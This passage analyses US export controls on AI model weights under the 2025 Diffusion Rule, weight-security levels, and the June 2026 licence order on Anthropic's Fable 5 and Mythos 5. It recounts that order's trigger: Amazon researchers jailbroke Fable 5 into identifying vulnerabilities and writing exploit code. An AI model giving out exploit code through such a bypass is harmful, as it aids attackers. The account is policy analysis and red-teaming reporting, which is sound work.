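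BIS knew of no open-weight model that had passed the threshold by January 2025. Llama 3.1, which Meta had published six months earlier, had 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ training operations, a little over a third of the threshold. BIS did not control smaller models because copies were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones. It expected the next generation of models, trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

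Counting operations is useful because a developer knows the total before training begins, while exactly what a model can do is unknown until people test it. But the total is only a rough guide to ability. BIS claimed only that more computing goes with better performance "given a fixed model architecture", and developers often change their designs. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published V3, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of Llama's total. V3 still beat Llama on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported.

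A count of training operations also leaves out the computing a model uses to answer a question, and some models do much better on hard problems when they can reason for longer. The count can understate the ability of a distilled model too, because distillation can give a small model much of a large one's ability with far fewer operations. BIS called its measure a "reasonable proxy" and promised to consider better ones.

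### The two exemptions

Open-weight models were exempt whatever their size. A company could also train a published model further and keep the result private without bringing it under the entry, as long as the extra training stayed below a limit. That limit was at least 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about half of what Meta had used for Llama 3.1.

BIS also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. Someone who could download the stronger model would have no reason to steal the weaker one. The exemption built a version of the foreign availability test into the entry, so companies would not have to petition for relief each time the technology advanced. They could classify their own models using official guidance or ask BIS to do it.

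BIS explained this second exemption as a comparison of two models' capabilities, but the entry compared training operations. It exempted a closed model trained with fewer operations than the number "needed" to train a model as capable as the best published one, judged by a combination of widely used benchmarks. Suppose the best published model took 10²⁵ operations to train, and a less efficient laboratory used 2 × 10²⁶ to train a worse closed model. The worse model would be exempt under BIS's explanation, but the entry's literal wording might still cover it, because far fewer operations were needed to train the published model. Officials would have had to settle this in guidance.

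### Who could receive the weights

Sending covered weights to any country required a licence, but a licence exception removed that requirement for many companies based in 18 trusted places. These were Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union. The list did not include Poland, Israel, India or Singapore.

Whether a company needed a licence depended on its home country as well as its location. A British company could receive weights in London without a licence. It could also keep them in Brazil if the building met the rule's security conditions. A Brazilian company needed a licence in either place, and BIS would review its application with a presumption of denial. No one could use the licence exception to send weights to China or the other countries under a US arms embargo.

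The entry also covered the weights of models that Americans had no part in making, if those models were trained on chips covered by US export rules. A French company that trained a closed model above the threshold on such chips in Paris would have needed permission from Washington to sell a copy to a Brazilian bank. Fine-tuning the model on other chips would not have changed that. BIS justified this by arguing that nobody could train such a model without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers were using ones made with US technology.

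BIS warned cloud companies that they might be aiding and abetting a violation if a customer exported model weights without a licence. The American subsidiary of an Emirati firm, for example, might rent machines in Virginia, train a model on them and own the weights. BIS saw a substantial risk that the subsidiary would send the weights to the Emirates. The cloud company was supposed to ask the customer whether it planned to export the weights and, if so, either apply for a licence or tell the customer to apply.

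The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put no new restriction on using models through an API, in keeping with its earlier advisory opinions on software used over the internet. A Brazilian bank could therefore use a French or American model through an API as much as it liked, and could also collect the model's answers to train another model, a technique called distillation.

### Guarding the file

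To prevent theft, the rule set security conditions for some weights stored abroad. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the regulation in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, lists these conditions. The data centre had to meet standards based on FedRAMP High, the strictest level that US agencies use for unclassified cloud services, and an outside assessor had to certify this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. The operator needed either guards patrolling around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

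These are serious precautions, but it is doubtful that they would stop a determined intelligence agency. The RAND researchers led by Sella Nevo set out their five security levels in 2024 according to the attacker each should defeat:

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Opportunistic professional | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
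| 3 | Criminal gang or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency, routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state agency, top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* listed 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to planting faulty hardware. Among other measures, it recommended keeping few copies of the file, letting few people reach it and putting it behind tightly restricted interfaces. In its assessment, no company could reach the highest of its five security levels soon, or without government help.

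Companies publish little about how well they guard their weights. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stricter protections when it released Claude Opus 4. It designed them to stop criminals, terrorists and most other attackers without a state's resources, and did not claim that they would stop a government that specifically targeted the company. The protections are probably near RAND's third level, although Anthropic uses its own scale. A state that wanted the weights might therefore have had a reasonable chance of getting them, whatever the export rules required.

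One of Anthropic's measures limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. This works because the file is large. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which would take more than six months to send over a connection limited to one megabit a second. The source code of PGP, the email encryption program of the 1990s, would have taken seconds. But two terabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive, so a network limit does not stop an employee with physical access from copying the weights.

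The rule was weakest at controlling insiders' access. Showing controlled technology to a foreign employee normally counts as a "deemed export", but BIS exempted permanent employees of companies based in the United States or the trusted countries. Without this exemption, the rule would have been very disruptive, because so many AI researchers are foreign. The weights control also set no security standard for copies that stayed in the United States, where American developers keep much of what a thief would want to steal.

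### How open models would have shrunk the control

Under the second exemption, a closed model stayed controlled only until someone released an equally capable open one. The gap between open and closed models therefore roughly determined how long each closed model would stay controlled. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2024 that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 it put the average gap at about three months, but it used a different measure, so comparing the two estimates does not show exactly how much the gap narrowed.

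Suppose a company finishes a closed model in January that is well above the threshold and ahead of every published model. If published models take a year to catch up, its weights need a licence until the following January. If they take three months, the control ends in April, possibly before officials have decided on an application. The entry would then cover only the last few months' models from a handful of developers at any time.

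BIS intended at least some of this. It expected strong models to keep appearing abroad, which would make controls on anything behind the frontier ineffective. A short delay might still have been useful, since BIS wanted time to understand each generation of models and develop protections before the weights spread. If a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, a three-month delay gives companies a chance to fix many of them first, though it would make little difference to a government building up its own AI industry.

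The exemption also let whoever published the best open model determine when American companies no longer needed a licence. A Chinese laboratory could have lifted the requirement by publishing a model's weights. An open model might also match a closed one on average across common benchmarks, which mostly test skills such as mathematics and programming, while remaining far behind it in designing pathogens. The closed model could then be exported without a licence even though it could help a terrorist in ways the open model could not.

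### For and against restricting open release

The rule treated a private sale much more strictly than a public release. An American company that wanted to send its weights to one hospital in Brazil needed a licence, which BIS would probably have refused. The company could have posted the same file on a public website without a licence, and anyone could have downloaded it, including people in Iran. Encryption rules in the 1990s had nearly the opposite problem, since officials worried most about people posting programs online.

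Much of the case for restricting open release follows from BIS's reasoning. If the theft of one copy of a dangerous model would be an irreversible disaster, publishing the model would be at least as bad, because anyone could then remove its safeguards. BIS did not dispute this, but it judged that open models were "for now" too weak for the danger to outweigh the benefits, and said the government would keep watching. The first open model to prove that judgement wrong could appear without warning, and officials would have no power to stop its release.

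But open models have considerable benefits. BIS pointed to small research groups that study whether models are safe and build defences against cyberattacks. Many of the best translation programs came from small firms that had adapted open models. With a closed model, these groups and firms can do only what the developer permits. Governments and independent researchers can also examine an open model themselves rather than rely on what the company reports.

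By late 2025, Chinese companies were publishing most of the strongest open-weight models, so a US ban on publishing weights would have stopped Meta and other American developers and left everyone else to download Chinese models. The part of the rule on foreign-made models could in theory have covered a Chinese model trained on American chips, but the US government has no way of removing a file from servers in China. American AI developers would have been in a similar position to American software companies in 1999, when customers could choose from hundreds of foreign encryption products.

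This last objection is strong against a general ban, but it depends on foreign developers having something equally dangerous to publish. If an American company were about to release a model far better than any other at helping people make biological weapons, stopping the release would delay access to that capability until other developers caught up. Even a year's delay might be worthwhile if it kept the capability from small groups that could never train such a model themselves. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would not identify that model. Officials would have to test it before release, and the rule gave them no power to require that.

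### What enforcement would have rested on

BIS would have depended on developers to count their training operations, classify their models and keep the weights where the rule allowed, because it could not have searched the internet for smuggled copies. A deliberate violation of US export law can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, but investigators would first have had to learn that someone had copied the weights.

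Several things would have made the rule easier to enforce. Few companies could afford to train models at the scale it covered, and all of them needed large numbers of chips in buildings that are hard to hide. Cloud companies knew which customers had rented enough machines for long enough to train such a model. Most importantly, developers already wanted to keep their weights secret from competitors. According to BIS, the most advanced closed weights were "closely held". The rule would therefore have changed little for developers, except when they wanted to store a model in a foreign data centre to serve customers nearby.

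That makes compliance likely but also limits what the rule could have achieved, since it mostly required companies to do what they were already doing. It would have mattered more for a developer tempted to sell its weights to a wealthy foreign buyer, or one that chose a cheap data centre over a secure one. BIS had little leverage over a Chinese developer using American chips beyond refusing it more chips, which the government was already trying to do.

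### Suspended by press release

Nobody ever had to comply with the rule, which took effect on 13 January 2025 but gave exporters until 15 May to prepare. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department, by then under President Trump, announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. In its press release, the department called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

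The announcement was made in a press release, which does not repeal a regulation. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect, so that Congress can block them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that this requirement applied to the announcement. It issued the decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), on 12 May.

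The Commerce Department had argued that it was only starting to repeal the Diffusion Rule and telling the public how it would use its discretion. GAO accepted that the repeal was not yet final. But it found that the instruction to officials to stop enforcing the rule against anyone was final, and concluded that this instruction was a new rule, which the department should have sent to Congress. The Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, and the law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that they had no legally valid exemption from it.

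A company that exported covered weights without a licence during this period was therefore probably breaking a rule that the government had promised not to enforce. Prosecution was unlikely, but the company had only a press release to rely on if officials changed their minds. This was far from the "transparent, predictable, and timely" controls that BIS had promised when it issued the rule, citing the 2018 export control law.

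After 18 months of uncertainty, the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, as part of a new rule on chips and remote access to them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists ECCN 4E091 among the provisions removed. The entry was still in the regulations in June, when the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models.

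## The June 2026 licence order on Anthropic's models

The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic by sending it an is-informed letter that treated access to its models as an export. The department did not rely on ECCN 4E091, the suspended entry for model weights. A control on weights would not have affected ordinary customers, who never receive the weights. The order lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on it.

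### From release to return

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a limited group of companies and institutions, warning that it was too good at finding software flaws to distribute widely. By early June about 200 firms had access through this programme, Project Glasswing, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing members, for defensive work. Fable 5 went on sale to the public with safeguards that blocked many questions about cybersecurity and biology and passed them to an older model, Opus 4.8.

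Two days later Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, reportedly told senior officials that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to give out restricted information about cyberattacks. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. *A warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026) says it is unclear whether the government had asked for the tests.

Anthropic received the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The company needed a licence to export either model to any country, or to give access to any foreign person anywhere. This requirement covered its own foreign employees in the United States, unless they were permanent residents. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

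US citizens could still legally use both models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both for everyone. The UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing them at the time, also lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June a second letter allowed listed "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, presumably because officials could check a short list of users. On 30 June the department lifted the remaining controls, and the next day Fable 5 returned worldwide with a new classifier. Mythos 5 was at first limited to a set of US organisations while Anthropic discussed wider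 access with the government.

### What Amazon found

Most public descriptions of the jailbreak come from Anthropic. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said that Amazon's prompts had led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, mentioned the vulnerabilities but not the code. It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and called the vulnerabilities minor and already known.

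Officials described the jailbreak as much more serious. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, wrote that it made a "cyber weapon" operable. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed export controls when he refused. Other officials told Politico they had spent hours asking the company to work with them.

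Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. A person familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had 90 minutes to pull the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat. Another source told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. But Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Both accounts could be true if the request came after the launch, or if different agencies were talking to the company.

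The two sides mostly disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic later found that many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the demonstration code, even its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result and did not report how many attempts each model needed. But outside security experts also thought other models could do the same, so the jailbreak probably gave attackers little they could not already get.

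### Other reported motives

Some reports suggest that officials were already unhappy with Anthropic. The administration had been considering export controls on the company's models for several weeks, according to a Washington Post report cited in Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*. Financial News (2026) reported that White House officials told the Post that Anthropic had submitted a list of 111 organisations for early access to Mythos, then expanded access beyond what the government had approved.

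One of the recipients was SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator. Days before the order, the White House had the company's access revoked over alleged ties to China, according to a Wired report cited in Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. SK Telecom denied any involvement. Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

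Others saw the order as punishment. The administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, during the dispute over military use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out, though Sacks denied any connection. In Anthropic's lawsuit over the earlier measures, the US District Court for the Northern District of California described the record the government had submitted to justify them as "slim" (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). This is only indirect evidence about the June order, because the lawsuit concerned different decisions.

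Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, doubts that anyone will ever know which grievance was decisive. More than one could have contributed, since officials who already distrusted the company and had export controls in mind would have reacted quickly to Jassy's warning. The government let both models return within three weeks, after Anthropic had blocked the technique, which fits a security motive somewhat better than a punitive one.

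### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, which let lawyers examine its legal basis. The letter cited two powers. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this section before. The second, from the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

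The military-intelligence rule is poorly suited to an order covering the whole world. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for a licence requirement on every foreign person. Is-informed letters usually concern particular customers, such as Chinese buyers of chips, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

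The government could answer that banning only users who admit to being in China would achieve little, because a Chinese agency can open an account from anywhere. But the agency could also recruit an American to open the account, and the order left Americans free to use the models. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* suggests, more simply, that officials wanted the model withdrawn and that export control was the only legal tool immediately available.

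Both powers apply only to exports of goods, software or technology. Technology in this sense has to serve some other item, but the letter named only the two models. Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggests that some of a model's answers might count as technology, but the order was not limited to particular answers.

The department would also have had to show that something was exported. Because the weights stayed on the provider's machines, the department would have had to argue that answering a foreigner's prompt "releases" the model to that person. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology. Seeing an item briefly or having potential access to it is not necessarily enough. A Fable 5 user sees an answer, but not the weights, design or source code.

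BIS's own advisory opinions on remote use also count against the order. In the first, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) reasoned that a company renting out computing power sends the customer no goods, software or technology, and added that providers did not have to ask about customers' nationality. Anthropic had to shut down both models in 2026 because it could not do this kind of check.

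The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concluded that no software is exported when foreigners run a program on an American server without downloading it. Even foreign governments could therefore use certain restricted encryption programs this way without a licence.

These opinions leave the Commerce Department some room to restrict remote services. The 2014 opinion says "there may be export of technology" when someone uses a program remotely, but does not specify the circumstances. The 2009 opinion says a provider still needs a licence if it knows its service will directly help someone make chemical or biological weapons. That rule suits AI models better in one respect, since it can restrict a service even if nothing is exported. But it applies only if the provider knows about the weapons work, and the opinion does not extend it to hacking.

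The department's best argument is probably distillation. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of distilling its models. If enough of a model's answers can transfer much of its ability to another model, giving access to it begins to resemble handing over the technology.

The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing AI models to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule exempts object code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, access to a model should not count as a release merely because a customer could distil it. The comparison is imperfect, because distillation may be easier and more useful than reconstructing source code. But very few customers distil models, and a lawyer who uses one to write a memo does not receive its abilities in any lasting form.

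Congress seems to have doubted that BIS could regulate remote access. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give it that power, which would have been largely unnecessary if BIS already had it.

The order had a stronger legal basis for Anthropic's own staff. Weights are the part of a model that most clearly counts as technology, so letting a foreign engineer work with them may well be a deemed export. BIS's 2011 opinion, as summarised in the Export Compliance Training Institute's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*, exempted foreign staff who maintain a cloud company's servers, though only for customers' files. But a ban on foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, as Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

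The government might have used sanctions law instead, since the Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia. But that law bars the government from restricting "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. On the available evidence, the Commerce Department had a reasonable case for restricting access to the weights but a weak one for cutting off ordinary users abroad.

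### The lawsuit that ended early

The only known court challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. It sued in Washington on 23 June. Some of its programmers were Canadians working from Canada, so part of its team would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to keep Fable 5 running for Americans. The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" in its complaint, quoted in The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026).

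Legion argued that the order went beyond what Congress had authorised and asked the court to cancel it. The company might have had trouble getting a ruling, because the 2018 Act exempts export decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. Courts can still consider whether an agency exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

Legion dropped the case after access returned. One of its lawyers said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the case "was never just about Legion", and argued that an agency could still shut off commercial AI without warning, evidence or process. Daniel Bernstein's encryption case had ended similarly, when the government loosened its rules before a higher court could settle the question.

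Anthropic had more at stake than Legion but did not join the suit. It obeyed the order, publicly disagreed with it, and later thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter. The company had recently filed confidentially to go public at a valuation of more than $900 billion, so it had much more to gain from a quick settlement than from a legal precedent.

### Added risk or dangerous ability

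There are two possible tests for restricting a model: whether it adds risk beyond what adversaries can already get, and whether it has a dangerous ability at all. Hoefer thinks the June order fell between these tests, and that officials were choosing between them without admitting it.

The best argument for restricting a model only when it adds to existing risk is that other restrictions do a lot of harm and achieve little. If a hacker can get the same help from Kimi K2.7, withdrawing Fable 5 hurts American companies and their customers but barely inconveniences the hacker. The best argument for restricting a model based on its abilities alone is that officials who wait for proof that an ability is new may act only after it has spread.

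Anthropic defended itself with the added-risk test, but the result of that test depends on what is compared. The company compared what Amazon had obtained from Fable 5 with what other models could produce, and found nothing new. However, Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only safeguards kept those abilities from the public. If officials compared the underlying model with its rivals, the added risk was large, and even a harmless bypass suggested that the safeguards might fail.

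According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, Amazon's report convinced officials that more serious jailbreaks were on the way. Anthropic replied that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, despite thousands of hours of testing before the release. It also argued that no developer can prevent every narrow bypass, so recalling models over them would essentially stop all new releases.

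Anthropic is right that a model cannot be required to resist every jailbreak. But it also thought someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, so officials had reason to worry about a model whose safeguards held back abilities greater than those of any other developer's model. A workable rule might require testing for models with dangerous abilities and, when a model's safeguards fail, base the response on how much risk the failure adds.

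The administration seems to have had something like the first part of such a rule in mind. An official told Axios that no other model on the market exceeded Mythos's level, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government before release. No published standard defined that level or linked test results to restrictions.

### The security researchers' protest

Many of the people the order was supposed to protect opposed it. On 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, asked the government in an open letter to lift the restrictions. More than a hundred technology and security executives had signed by the time Bloomberg Government published *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. They argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it".

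In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said that Fable 5's ability to demonstrate a vulnerability seemed to have alarmed the White House. Attackers can build on such demonstrations, but defenders use them to understand and fix flaws. He said that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration into a fully automated attack, and that Fable 5 could not find all the security bugs in a program as large as Linux. A researcher who had reviewed Amazon's findings described them as "questions normal defenders would ask AI", according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

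Many of the protesters worked for companies that used or sold AI tools, so they were not neutral. But they had a good point about who loses from a public ban, and security researchers had made much the same objection to the intrusion software rules of 2015. The protesters also acknowledged in their letter that Fable 5's safeguards were so strict that security professionals had joked about them on launch day, which suggests that losing Fable 5 hurt defenders less than losing Mythos 5.

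Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, also objects that attempts at perfect control of digital technology have generally failed, and that access to a model in the cloud may be even harder to regulate than software. The record on encryption and spyware supports the general claim, but it is less relevant to a model that runs only on a provider's machines, because no copies are in circulation. Hundreds of millions of people lost access to Fable 5 within hours of a single letter. However, Anthropic could not exclude only foreigners, so a control meant to distinguish between users applied to all of them.

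Foreign substitutes are a more serious problem for this kind of control. Customers who lose an American model can turn to Chinese open-weight models, which no provider can switch off. Politicians in France and Britain called for AI that Washington could not withdraw. Froman expects some countries to accept weaker models in return for that independence. Such controls could help foreign companies sell their own products, as export limits on encryption did in the 1990s.

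### Voluntary review, with a threat behind it

Anthropic had to make concessions to get its models back. It trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also interrupted more harmless programming work. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The company also committed itself to:

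- giving the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards;
- reporting significant jailbreaks and misuse to officials quickly;
- providing staff and computing power for joint research;
- working towards a shared, voluntary safety standard for the industry.

Anthropic began drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds beyond what existing tools offer, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. A common scale would have helped in June, when officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to describe what Amazon had found.

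The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) points out that the settlement produced no public standard for what had triggered the order or what had satisfied the government. It warns that companies may disclose fewer weaknesses if disclosure can lead to a recall. That worry is reasonable, although in this case another company reported the weakness.

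Ten days before the letter, President Trump had already signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to create classified tests of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for sharing the most capable models. Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government and the developer would choose together.

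The executive order also states that nothing in that section authorises compulsory licensing of new models. The June letter did not formally contradict this, because it relied on export law, but its practical effect on Anthropic was much the same as that of a licensing system.

OpenAI accepted a similar arrangement without receiving a public order. On 26 June, at the administration's request, it released a preview of GPT-5.6 only to partners approved by the government, and promised wider access within weeks. OpenAI called this a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process. The company had just seen what could happen to a developer that refused, so its cooperation is weak evidence that it would have limited the release voluntarily.

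The arrangements became more formal on 29 September, when AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). In December Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

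Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is also a vice chair of the White House's AI task force and manages its relations with the laboratories. In October he agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He cited the old limits on encryption as a precedent and said that Anthropic was under controls within two hours of refusing to withdraw its model.

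Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President George W. Bush, called the episode an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". It may still have been effective, because the government obtained early access, extra safeguards and a say in who used the strongest models first, without defending its legal theory in court. But a company with less to lose, or one willing to wait for a court to rule, could challenge that theory.

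No second licence order on an AI model appears to have become public by early December 2026. The remote-access rule that BIS issued in November covers chips and servers, not models. But is-informed letters are confidential, and the public learned of the June letter mainly because Anthropic had to explain why its models had disappeared.

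## Company limits on who may use a model and what it will answer

Anthropic had kept its strongest model from the public for two months before the Commerce Department acted in June 2026, although no law required it to. Companies impose most of the restrictions that users of AI models encounter. AI developers select some of their customers, refuse to serve certain countries, check identities, block questions and close accounts.

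### Choosing the users

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It wanted them to fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool.

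In June Anthropic added 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare companies. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic chose partners by how much damage an attack on their software could do. It estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a dangerous model, but it left out most of the people who defend smaller networks.

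In October Anthropic opened applications to a wider group, under rules set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). There are three tiers:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real. Individuals can apply.
- Red Team Access is for organisations whose staff attack systems with the owner's permission. Up to 75 people in each can use the model to develop working attacks.
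- Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids and flight software, for up to 25 people in each organisation. Anthropic reviews these applications together with the US government, and the Glasswing members are moving to this tier.

OpenAI started a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. It began with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that individual members must pass a government ID check and, since September, log in with a hardware-backed passkey. OpenAI acknowledges on its application page for businesses, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it does not expect such measures to prevent all misuse.

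### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a tester at a small security firm in Lisbon wants Claude to write a working exploit for a flaw in a client's server. The client has agreed to the test.

Anthropic first checks where a customer is and who owns it. It does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, according to *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The Lisbon firm passes both checks. If its account later shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, Anthropic can demand proof of identity and will ban the account if nobody provides it.

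The tester then sends her request to a publicly available model, where a classifier checks it. The classifier cannot verify that the client has agreed, and a criminal might send the same words. The classifier may block the request or, as with Fable 5, pass it to an older, weaker model.

Her firm therefore applies for Red Team Access. It must supply its legal name, address and registration number, and the person applying must prove who they are. If the firm has no recognised accreditation, it must also have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with professional certificates and show a recent contract, report or client reference. It must confirm that it runs background checks on staff.

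This layer corresponds to a chemical supplier's customer check. A careful supplier of thiodiglycol would also ask who the buyer is, what they will make with it and whether they plan to resell it. Anthropic asks about resale too, and a firm needs separate approval to use the model in work for clients. Under that approval, only the firm's own staff may prompt the model, and clients receive only finished results.

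Once Anthropic approves a firm, the model refuses fewer of the firm's requests, but no tier of access permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or the mass destruction of data.

The last layer is monitoring. A chemical supplier cannot see what happens to a drum after delivering it, whereas an AI company can record each request and look for patterns that no single request would reveal. Anthropic makes such record-keeping a condition of the programme, although organisations that are already exempt can remain so for internal work. If the company finds misuse, it can close the account, but it cannot take back attack code that the user has already received.

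### When an answer is an export

These checks are voluntary, but Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that US law already restricts some of what a model may tell foreigners. The EAR control "technology", and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules on weapons, control "technical data". Both terms cover information needed to develop or produce certain items, regardless of who or what wrote it. A usable design for a missile guidance system would therefore need a licence whether an engineer emailed it abroad or a model produced it in a chat.

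If a model gives such a design to a user in China, someone has to count as the exporter. The essay assigns responsibility to the company that runs the model, because the user is the recipient and the company decides who gets access and which safeguards apply. Civil penalties for export violations don't depend on intent, so the company could be liable even if the user tricked the model.

This argument is narrower and stronger than the one behind the June order on Anthropic. The order treated access to a model as the export, whereas this argument applies to a particular text that the user actually receives.

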